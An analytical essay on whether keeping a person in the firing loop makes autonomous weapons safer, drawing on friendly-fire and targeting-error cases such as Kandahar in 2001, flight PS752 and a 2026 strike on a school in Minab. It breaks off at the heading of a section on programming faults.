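# Friendly Fire, Targeting Errors and Hacking: The Practical Case for Keeping Humans in the Firing Loop

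## The practical case for a person in the firing loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had a few of them for decades, mostly guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against incoming fire, and the US military is now moving quickly to build artificial intelligence into many more weapons. Much of the public argument concerns whether it is moral or legal to let a machine decide to kill, and who is responsible when it does. A narrower, practical question is whether requiring a person to approve each shot makes a weapon safer for its own side and for bystanders. The answer matters even to an army with no interest in ethics, because a weapon that strikes the wrong target may hit the army's own troops.

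### One engagement, step by step

The firing loop is the sequence of detecting, identifying, choosing and attacking a target, including any decisions a person makes. A good example is C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), which protects American bases from incoming rounds. Paul Scharre describes how it works in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

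When someone fires a mortar at an air base, a network of radars detects, identifies and tracks the round. The system also tracks friendly aircraft in the area and draws a no-fire sector around them. It does not fire until an operator has checked that the object really is a rocket or a mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and has pressed a button. The system then aims at the round and fires until the round is destroyed.

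That button makes C-RAM a weapon with a human in the loop, meaning that it waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can switch to this mode, since a large enough salvo would overwhelm anyone who had to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, the weapon engages by itself and nobody can intervene while it does so. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries its own warhead, can search for enemy radars for more than two and a half hours and dives into one when it finds it. Its operators choose the search area but do not know which radar it will hit.

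The Pentagon sets out its own names for these arrangements in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the loop terms roughly as follows. The second column shows the practical difference.

| Control type | If the person does nothing | Pentagon term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The weapon holds its fire | Semi-autonomous | C-RAM |
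| Human on the loop | The weapon fires | Operator-supervised autonomous | Patriot air-defence missiles in automatic mode |
| Human out of the loop | The weapon fires, and nobody could have stopped it | Autonomous | Harpy |

The Pentagon's terms don't fit exactly. Its "autonomous" category covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. Its "semi-autonomous" category is broader than a rule that a person approves every shot, because the operator may select a "specific target group", such as one tank formation, and leave the rest to the weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, describes a difficult case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones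 may then hunt the tanks one by one.

A weapon's hardware also does not determine the type of human control. Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, treats autonomy as a matter of degree for reasons like these. It also distinguishes the use of a weapon from the earlier stage when commanders decide what to attack, sometimes with software that recommends targets. This distinction matters for safety because a mistake made at the earlier stage looks like a valid order when it reaches the firing loop.

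### What counts as a failure

A firing loop can fail in two opposite ways. An unintended engagement is a strike on people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, whether friendly, civilian or neutral. The Department of Defense's definition is nearly the same but also includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", so a strike on the right target can count if it does too much harm around it. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an unintended engagement that hits one's own or allied forces. The opposite error is a missed target, a real target wrongly allowed to pass. At the air base, an unintended engagement might bring down a friendly helicopter, and missing a target would mean that the mortar round lands.

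Air-defence crews guard against friendly fire partly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange that lets an aircraft or vehicle show it is friendly. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment doesn't reply either.

The directive, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in 2026, also defines failure itself. A weapon fails when it loses its intended function or cannot perform "as intended or designed". The definition comes with a long list of causes, and the mortar engagement gives most of them a place:

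- Human error: a technician enters the wrong position for a radar, and the system plots every track in the wrong spot. This is a configuration error, a wrong setting in a system whose program works as written.
- Software coding errors: a programmer's rule for recognising rockets also fits some aircraft.
- Cyber attack: an intruder alters the software, either directly or by way of a supplier.
- Jamming: the enemy drowns a radio signal in noise so that the system cannot receive it.
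- Spoofing: the enemy sends false signals that the system accepts as real.
- Unanticipated situations: every part works and nobody interferes, but something appears in the sky that the designers never considered.

The Pentagon's list of possible causes of failure also includes faulty interaction between person and machine, along with malfunctions, lost communications and decoys. So the department already treats the operator as one of many possible sources of failure, and a case for keeping people in the loop has to start by acknowledging that.

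In its definition, the department says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", not holding fire altogether. A weapon that never fired would never hit a friend, so missed targets have to count as well.

### Scharre's argument

Scharre starts by assuming that the weapon can do its basic job lawfully under most conditions, and he allows that in normal operation it may well do better than a person. He then asks what happens when it fails. These concessions make his conclusion harder to dismiss, because his argument is about the exceptions, which a good average record doesn't rule out.

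Even a weapon that works as designed can go wrong, because a machine carries out its instructions whether or not they suit the situation. This makes it reliable but also, in Scharre's word, "brittle." To keep control of it, the operator has to predict where it will go wrong, so as not to use it there, and be able to correct it when it goes wrong anyway. Prediction gets harder as weapons become more complex, because testers cannot try every combination of internal states and surroundings, and in war an opponent looks for the combinations they missed. Scharre draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents." Perrow argued that complex systems in which one fault passes quickly to the next part will sooner or later fail in ways that nobody foresaw, however careful their owners are. If he is right, prediction will always have gaps, and operators will have to rely a good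 deal on correction.

The person in the loop can correct a weapon's errors. If a weapon needs approval before each shot, a fault can lead to repeated wrong attacks only if the operator keeps approving them. An autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition, so it has a greater damage potential, which is the harm it can do before someone stops it. Scharre compares the operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices plunge, a comparison that also appears in *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, an April 2015 commentary in Defense One.

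The person is only supposed to keep the error from being repeated. Scharre accepts that an operator may not notice the fault until after the first wrong strike, and people were at the controls when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

Sometimes a person does catch the first error. Scharre's most dramatic example is from September 26, 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do." Petrov used knowledge that lay outside the machine's data, but one case doesn't show how often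 other people in his position would judge as well. Nobody knows, either, what his superiors would have done with a report of an attack.

### Three jobs for one person

Scharre distinguishes three of the jobs a person in the loop can do. As the essential operator, the person does something the weapon cannot work without. As the moral agent, the person weighs whether the attack is worth the harm it may cause. As the fail-safe, the person can alter or halt the attack if the weapon begins to fail or the circumstances change.

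During the air war over Kosovo, one crew did all three. On April 17, 1999, two American F-15E jets set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. Their weapon had a camera in its nose, and an officer in the aircraft steered it by remote control. The crew launched it at coordinates from headquarters. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. Analysts who later reviewed the tape could clearly see the church but found no definite radar.

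The officer was steering, so he was the essential operator. He and his crew made a moral decision that the target was not worth destroying a church, and they called off an attack that no longer matched its plan. The weapon had worked properly, and the error was most likely in the coordinates. A bomb that guided itself to the same point, with nobody watching, would have hit whatever stood there. Calling off the attack also depended on a clear picture, a working link and about nine seconds to think.

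Machines can take over these roles at different rates. A satellite-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but a crew that can see the target and abort the strike could still act as moral agent and fail-safe. Scharre thinks C-RAM could in theory complete engagements safely and lawfully by itself, and that its operator is there as a last check. He expects automation to replace the essential operator in many weapons, often with a gain in accuracy, but to have far more trouble replacing the moral agent and the fail-safe. The fail-safe matters most to the practical case because it is the role that remains when steering is automatic and moral arguments are set aside.

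### Two claims and the objections to them

Scharre makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a person in the loop limits the harm when a weapon fails. The second is that a person and a machine make fewer targeting errors when both contribute to a decision than either would alone. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, an operator might stop a malfunctioning weapon after a single bad shot, yet turn down so many real targets over a year of ordinary engagements that the machine would have done better without help. To test the first claim, one has to examine how failures unfold and what ended them. The second requires error rates, ideally for the person, the machine and the pair on the same set of targets, with missed targets counted as errors.

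Scharre offers much more on harm than on teams of people and machines. His main support for such teams is an analogy with chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov launched a form of the game in which people play with computer assistance. Scharre reported in 2016 that such pairs played better than people or computers alone. But he added in a footnote that in games with 30 to 60 seconds for a move, which is a long time in air defence, the person added nothing and might even do harm. He expected the same to become true of slower games as computers improved.

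He names the main objections himself. People make targeting errors too, and can make more when they use a machine, because they tend to accept its output without enough checking (automation bias). People are also slow. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Patriot and the US Navy's ship-defence guns, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. An operator away from the weapon also needs a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam and which works poorly under water. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal engagements, granted in a 2026 paper that lost communications are the strongest operational reason for taking the person out of the loop. But it argued that they also leave nobody able to call back a weapon that goes wrong.

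## How often people alone hit the wrong target

To judge whether a machine makes too many targeting errors, we need to know how many errors people make without it, and nobody has a good figure. Calculating an error rate means dividing wrong decisions by all decisions, but armies don't record most of the occasions when a soldier looked at a possible target and rightly held fire. They do count victims, and analysts have studied some of the mistakes closely. Even a sniper has a scope and a radio, so "people alone" here means that people identified the target and chose to attack it.

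### Friendly fire as a share of casualties

Friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties (19 of 109) in major combat in Iraq in 2003, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations. CNA does not specify whether it included the wounded, but the total is so small that it almost certainly counts only deaths.

The 17 percent figure is a share of the harm that US forces suffered, not of the attacks they made, so it depends on how deadly the enemy was as well as on how many mistakes the Americans made. Suppose the enemy caused the other 90 deaths. If Iraqi forces had been ten times as deadly and the Americans had made the same mistakes, the share would have been 19 of 919, or about 2 percent.

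A single incident can also change the share greatly. At Nasiriyah on March 23, 2003, American A-10 ground-attack aircraft killed at least ten US Marines. If those ten are among CNA's 19, excluding the attack lowers the share to 9 of 99, or 9 percent. CNA's figure covers only American victims. It leaves out civilians and a British soldier whom two A-10 pilots killed near Basra on March 28.

The choice of total matters just as much. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. It attributes three to friendly fire, all F-15E fighters that came down over Kuwait on the same day.

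| What the total counts | Friendly fire | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US casualties, major combat in Iraq, 2003 | 19 | 109 | 17% |
| F-15Es destroyed, Iran war | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| F-15Es destroyed or damaged, Iran war | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| All US aircraft lost or damaged, Iran war | 3 | 81 | 4% |

A count of deaths would leave out the same three aircraft, because all six crew members ejected safely. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that seven Americans had been killed in action by June 30. If the six had died, friendly fire would have caused at least 6 of 13 deaths, close to half.

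Figures for war in general are even less reliable. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) mentions estimates that friendly fire accounts for up to 20 percent of all wartime casualties, but gives no source.

### How people misidentify a target

CNA's analysts found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In these cases the attackers hit what they were aiming at but were wrong about what it was. They had linked intelligence to the wrong person, misread someone's appearance or behaviour, or lost track of what was happening around them.

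In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge, near a position the enemy had attacked from before. The post had been attacked every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over his back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

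The pilots near Basra noticed something orange on the vehicles below, thought it might be a panel marking them as friendly, and checked with their controller, who told them they were well clear of friendly forces. They decided the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked.

Mistakes can also grow as information passes from one person to another. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a US Special Forces team was expecting an attack, and a Predator drone crew spent about three and a half hours watching vehicles they took to be hostile. Analysts studying the same video at another site told the crew that children were present. The team on the ground never learned this because it heard only from the crew, which made the vehicles sound more threatening than the analysts did. Helicopters attacked the vehicles about 12 kilometres from the team. The pilots stopped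 when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that women were present. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

The helicopter pilots did what Scharre wants from a fail-safe, though only after the first missiles had hit. At Nasiriyah, this took much longer. A company of Marines in a heavy firefight called for air support, unaware that another company had crossed a bridge. The A-10 pilots were told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge, and they made at least eight attacks there. When the Marines under attack tried to retreat across the bridge, the other company told the pilots not to let them. About twenty minutes passed before anyone suspected friendly fire. A person controlled each attack, but all the attacks relied on the same false report.

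### Moving decisions away from the trigger

CNA concludes from such cases that having a person at the trigger does not remove the risk. At United Nations talks in 2017, one observer worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. CNA answered that US soldiers in Afghanistan had several times killed people who seemed to be a threat, and learned only later that those people were mentally ill or impaired.

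CNA puts more faith in the earlier steps of targeting. In May 2009 an incident at Bala Balouk in Afghanistan killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates, after several earlier attempts to reduce such deaths had failed. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force, then changed how it prepared operations. Planners looked for risks to civilians in advance and placed snipers in key positions so that troops would need artillery and bombs less. Intelligence staff worked out what normal life in an area looked like, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake farming for an ambush. Civilian casualties from the force's operations fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own safety. CNA attributes this mainly to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a later CNA paper, likewise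 criticises common fears about military AI for overlooking the larger process in which armed forces use weapons.

This is good evidence that preparation helps, although McChrystal changed many things at once, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. It is weaker evidence about the person at the trigger, because a study of mistakes leaves out most of the cases in which the last check worked. The earlier steps can go wrong too, as they probably did when headquarters sent the F-15E crew over Serbia to a church.

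### When every source agrees

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The Rangers hit the wrong location and wounded two of their own, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

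The three sources may not have been independent checks, in which case their agreement justified less confidence than it normally would. The intercepts gave everyone reason to expect an enemy nearby, and the snipers and machine-gunners were both watching for one, probably with much the same view. Ramos doesn't explain the error this way, and his account is too brief to settle the question.

He thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he does not conclude that a machine should have made the decision. In close ground combat, he thinks a person should still decide, because a soldier can infer what somebody intends, while a computer only matches patterns. His own case shows how an extra source of information might have helped, but it is weaker support for leaving the decision to a person, because human judgement is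 what failed that day.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

People misidentify targets even in the air, where Ramos thinks telling them apart is straightforward and concedes that autonomous weapons may work. At about 7 a.m. on March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said the mistake happened during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

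Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) both relay a Wall Street Journal report that, according to a US official, one Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 fighter fired three missiles at the American aircraft. Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before, and an Iranian drone attack on a port in Kuwait had killed six American soldiers. On March 5, after the Journal's report, New Lines Magazine wrote that the general consensus pointed to a Patriot missile battery on the ground.

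Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cites sources who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that the safe ejections suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. He found the mistake perplexing because a pilot should first query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, inspect it visually. In his view, merely flying past with its IFF switched off would not make an F-15E a lawful target, and the aircraft is hard to confuse with an Iranian one.

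In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait at under 50 feet and bombed an American base. They said the confusion led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot down the F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, treats the report that a single Kuwaiti fighter was responsible as uncorroborated, but Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated it as fact.

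The official account is less specific. CENTCOM opened an investigation in March. In late September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's October update says "friendly fire" but does not identify the shooter. CENTCOM's original phrase, "air defenses", could cover either a fighter or a missile battery.

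The difference matters when counting human errors. If the newspaper account is right, a person chose to fire each of three missiles, and having a human in the loop did not prevent the error from being repeated. If a Patriot fired, the case may be more relevant to how crews work with automated systems, as is the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024.

Another American fighter, an F-16, crashed on December 4, 2026. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that its pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The full investigation continues. The Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

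### Would a machine make fewer mistakes?

Many of these people were tired, under attack or expecting an enemy. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that machines could therefore do better. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for more information where a soldier might shoot first. It doesn't panic or want revenge. Designers may also be able to keep it from distorting new evidence to fit earlier assumptions, a habit that Arkin mentions in connection with the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects machines to make fewer mistakes than people, though not to be perfect.

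The attack in Kunar fits his argument well, because a machine with nothing to fear could have kept watching until the sickles were recognisable. Basra fits it less well, because the controller's answer was wrong and would also have misled a machine that relied on it. Explaining why people fail also doesn't show how often machines do. CNA recommends comparing the rates of unintended engagements for autonomous and other weapons, and suggests that a lower rate for autonomous weapons might count in their favour under the laws of war, as a precaution to protect civilians. Armies don't have the human error rate needed for that comparison.

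Even a fair comparison of averages could miss a rare failure that affects many weapons at once. In an invented example, a thousand weapons each make ten attacks per campaign. When people choose the targets, one attack in a hundred goes wrong, so each campaign has about 100 mistakes, spread among different crews on different days. Machines normally make half as many, about 50. But in one campaign out of a hundred, a shared flaw leads every machine to hit three wrong targets before anyone stops it, for a total of 3,000 mistakes. The machines still average fewer mistakes over the hundred campaigns, about 80 per campaign against 100. Someone who cares only about the total number of victims over many wars should therefore prefer the machines, but a commander whose army has to survive the next campaign might not. Trials run under the conditions of the other 99 campaigns would show only the usual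 50 mistakes and miss the shared flaw.

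## Configuration errors: wrong settings, alignments and data

A configuration error can mislead many machines at once, even if their software has no flaws. Someone may have entered a wrong number, set up a radar without specifying which way it faced, or left an old entry on a target list. A person who has to approve the shot may struggle to catch such an error, because approvers usually judge from a screen that shows the result of the same wrong input.

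### Four kinds of wrong input

- Default values: a device fills in a value when nobody has entered one, often after a restart. The value is a valid one, so nothing looks broken.
- Sensor alignment: a radar measures direction relative to its own vehicle or mounting. To plot an object on a map, the system also has to know which way the vehicle points. If that heading is wrong, every object appears at the right distance but in the wrong direction.
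- Identification codes: if a crew loads the wrong codes into its IFF equipment, friendly aircraft seem not to reply. Identification settings played a part in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and faulty IFF on the USS Gettysburg caused similar trouble in 2024.
- Stale target data: an entry in a database was right when an analyst made it, but the place has changed since.

These errors also last for different lengths of time. A default value may spoil a single attack. A misaligned radar misplaces everything it detects until the crew realigns it. An outdated database entry can do no harm for years and then send a missile to the wrong building on the first day of a war.

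### A battery change near Kandahar

On the morning of December 5, 2001, US Army Special Forces soldiers and their Afghan allies held the village of Showali Kowt, ten miles from Kandahar, the Taliban's last stronghold. Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim leader, was with them. One of the American commanders called for air strikes on Taliban fighters on the ridges across the river. An Air Force controller worked out the enemy's position with a handheld GPS receiver and radioed coordinates to a B-52 bomber.

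According to unnamed defence officials in the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, the controller had changed the receiver's batteries and had not re-entered the target. That model automatically displayed its own location after a battery change. He read out those coordinates, and a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb landed among the people who had requested the strike.

The bomb killed three Americans. The Pentagon initially reported five or six Afghan deaths, but Karzai's brother and one of his bodyguards told the newspaper that about 25 Afghans had died, and a CENTCOM spokesman said he had no reason to dispute that number. The officials who explained the cause spoke while the military was still investigating.

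StrategyPage (2002), a military news site and a weaker source, adds a detail that would help explain why the controller noticed nothing. A few minutes earlier, he had used the same receiver to direct Navy jets, which needed the position in degrees, minutes and seconds. He then had to recalculate it in decimal degrees for the bomber. A latitude of 31 degrees, 45 minutes and 36 seconds, for example, becomes 31.76 degrees. If this account is right, he was expecting the digits to change, so new digits after the battery change would not have looked suspicious.

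People approved this strike at every step. A commander requested it, the controller supplied the target and the bomber's crew released the weapon. The controller had the best chance to notice the error, since he could have compared the reading with his own position. The crew had less information, because people can release a bomb that steers itself to coordinates without ever seeing the target. The F-15E crew who spared the church in Serbia also had bad coordinates, but the camera in their weapon showed them what was there.

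A simple comparison of the target with the team's position would probably have caught the mistake, if the crew had known that position from another source. The distance would have been nearly zero, and military officials told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire*, that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) from such a large bomb. Asking the controller to repeat the coordinates would not have helped, because he would have read the same numbers from the display.

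### A misaligned radar outside Tehran

On January 8, 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, killing everyone on board. The Boeing 737-800 had just left Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport. The unit used a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries both a radar and short-range missiles.

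Iran's civil aviation authority published its account of the error that July. According to the defence publisher Janes (2020), the authority found that the crew had moved the vehicle within the Tehran area and failed to realign it with north, which left the system misaligned by 107 degrees. Canada's Forensic Team, in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, put the error at 105 degrees and reached much the same conclusion about its effect.

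The airliner was coming from the southeast, where the airport was. Southeast is 135 degrees clockwise from north, and adding the 105-degree error gives 240 degrees, a little west of southwest. The Canadian team concluded that the airliner would probably have seemed to the operator to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting a response.

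The crew had time to find the error, though the two investigations suggest different amounts. FlightGlobal reports that Iran's inquiry found that the unit moved at 04:54 that morning and that four other flights left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39. The Canadian team wrote that the operator had probably failed to align the unit, or to notice the misalignment, during the six hours after it was deployed. Even on the Iranian timetable, if the crew could see any of those four departures on the radar, they could have checked whether it appeared to come from the airport. An error of over 100 degrees would have made it appear to come from somewhere else.

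If the radar was already misaligned when those four flights took off, the misalignment alone can't explain why the crew attacked only the fifth. FlightGlobal calls this part of the story "hazy".

A person decided to fire, and the Canadian team described the launch as deliberate, although the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. Iran's inquiry also found that he had not obtained clear authorisation, so the procedure required a second approval before firing. Whether that approval would have saved the aircraft depends on what information the approving officer had. Data from other radars or a list of airport departures could have helped the officer recognise a passenger flight, but an officer who knew only that the unit was reporting a target from the southwest would have had nothing to check the report against.

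### An old entry for a building in Minab

On February 28, 2026, about an hour into the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a United Nations mission's figure of 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A Bloomberg investigation in September counted at least 123 children killed.

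The school stood next to an IRGC naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a fence put up between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, according to Defense One (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies American commanders with information about targets, still listed the building as part of the base. CENTCOM officers used that entry to produce coordinates, reportedly without checking it against current images or intelligence, according to Just Security.

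Several people could have seen the mistake. One analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but The Decoder, summarizing Bloomberg's findings, reports that the systems holding the information were not connected. The school had a website, and publicly available satellite images showed its civilian use. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the school also appeared in business listings. An ordinary online map might therefore have been enough to raise doubts about the target.

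Commanders also had a warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the software for preparing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency". The alerts concerned the age of the intelligence, and nobody has reported that they identified the building as a school. If much of the target list carried the same alert, commanders would have had little reason to check this building first. But they could see from the alerts that the list needed checking, whereas the controller's display at Kandahar had shown no such warning.

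CNN's sources said senior commanders approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had said in March that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, but this was his opinion, not the finding of an inquiry.

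### How much of the blame belongs to AI

The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up target selection. Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI, for the strike. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that Pentagon investigators had found several causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists these as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

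These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the database listed the building as part of a naval base, software that was working correctly could recommend it as a target, and so could a person using the same entry. Lawfare similarly argues that the problem lies in the Pentagon's targeting process, not in whether AI was part of it.

AI may still have made the old entry more dangerous by leaving less time to check it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

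Suppose an analyst needs two hours to check one building properly. Checking 1,000 buildings takes 2,000 hours, or a full working day for 250 analysts. If software produces targets ten times as fast and the number of analysts stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that this is already happening, and that the speed of the process is eroding the military's ability to verify targets, even though commanders still make the final decision.

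### The state of the inquiry

The military has not published its own explanation. According to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated within a week of the strike that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon assigned a separate investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted findings in April, but CENTCOM has not published them. By early July, the Defense Intelligence Agency had not begun the third stage of the assessment, a full review of the intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike, but a US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

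About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in mid-October that the Pentagon intended to withhold them until after the November midterm elections. On October 23, EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished. Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, without formally accepting responsibility.

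The explanation that the data was outdated rests on March press reports by The New York Times, Reuters and CNN, all citing unnamed sources. Their agreement is some evidence for it, but weaker than three separate investigations would be, because at least some of the sources were describing the same preliminary findings. The published images and the school's own website are firmer evidence that the building was recognisably a school. The unpublished report is most needed to explain why nobody removed the building from the list.

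### What changed in Maven

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and the military has tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before authorising a strike.

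The public sources are probably the most valuable addition. A program that rereads the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry can detect that it is old or contradicts itself, but not that a fence has gone up since it was written. A street map or a school's website is independent of the agency and can be right when its entry is wrong. Checking such sources would very likely have helped at Minab, where public information was plentiful. It would help less with a building that has no website and looks the same from above whether soldiers or families live in it.

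Two weaknesses remain. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong entry can remain after the system has flagged it and reappear in another target list. Flags also only work if someone acts on them, and according to CNN, commanders at Minab already had alerts and went ahead. It is unclear from reports of the changes whether an unresolved flag now blocks a strike or is only displayed beside it. As with the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, this determines whether the strike goes ahead if a busy officer does nothing.

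### What the approver has to know

In each of these cases, people decided to attack using information that contained the error. A human approver can still stop an attack based on a configuration error, but only if they have information that the error has not affected. This could be a view of the target (as over Serbia), a friendly position obtained from someone else, or the knowledge that a passenger jet leaves the airport at about that time.

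The number of people who approve a shot is therefore a poor measure of how well it has been checked. One officer who compares a database entry with an up-to-date photograph has used two sources, while five officers who read the same entry have used only one. A check is independent if an error in the first input would not carry over into it. A second reading of the Kandahar receiver would have shown the same wrong coordinates, but a separate report of the team's position would have exposed the error.

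Software can make some of these comparisons as well as a person can, and often faster. It could reject a target at the same position as the receiver that supplied it, or warn a radar crew when airliners seem to be taking off from a place with no runway. Such checks catch errors that designers anticipated. A person is better at catching other errors, such as a steeple where the plan shows a radar, but needs time and a second source of information to do so.

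Checking also takes time, and a commander who waits for better information will sometimes let a real target go. An air-defence crew may not have time to check during an engagement, so it has to check earlier, when it aligns the radar and loads the codes. Delay matters less when the target is a fixed building. Albergotti's sources described the Minab site as a known fixed target, which analysts could have checked at any time in the years before the war.

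## Programming faults: the Patriot shootdowns and other cases

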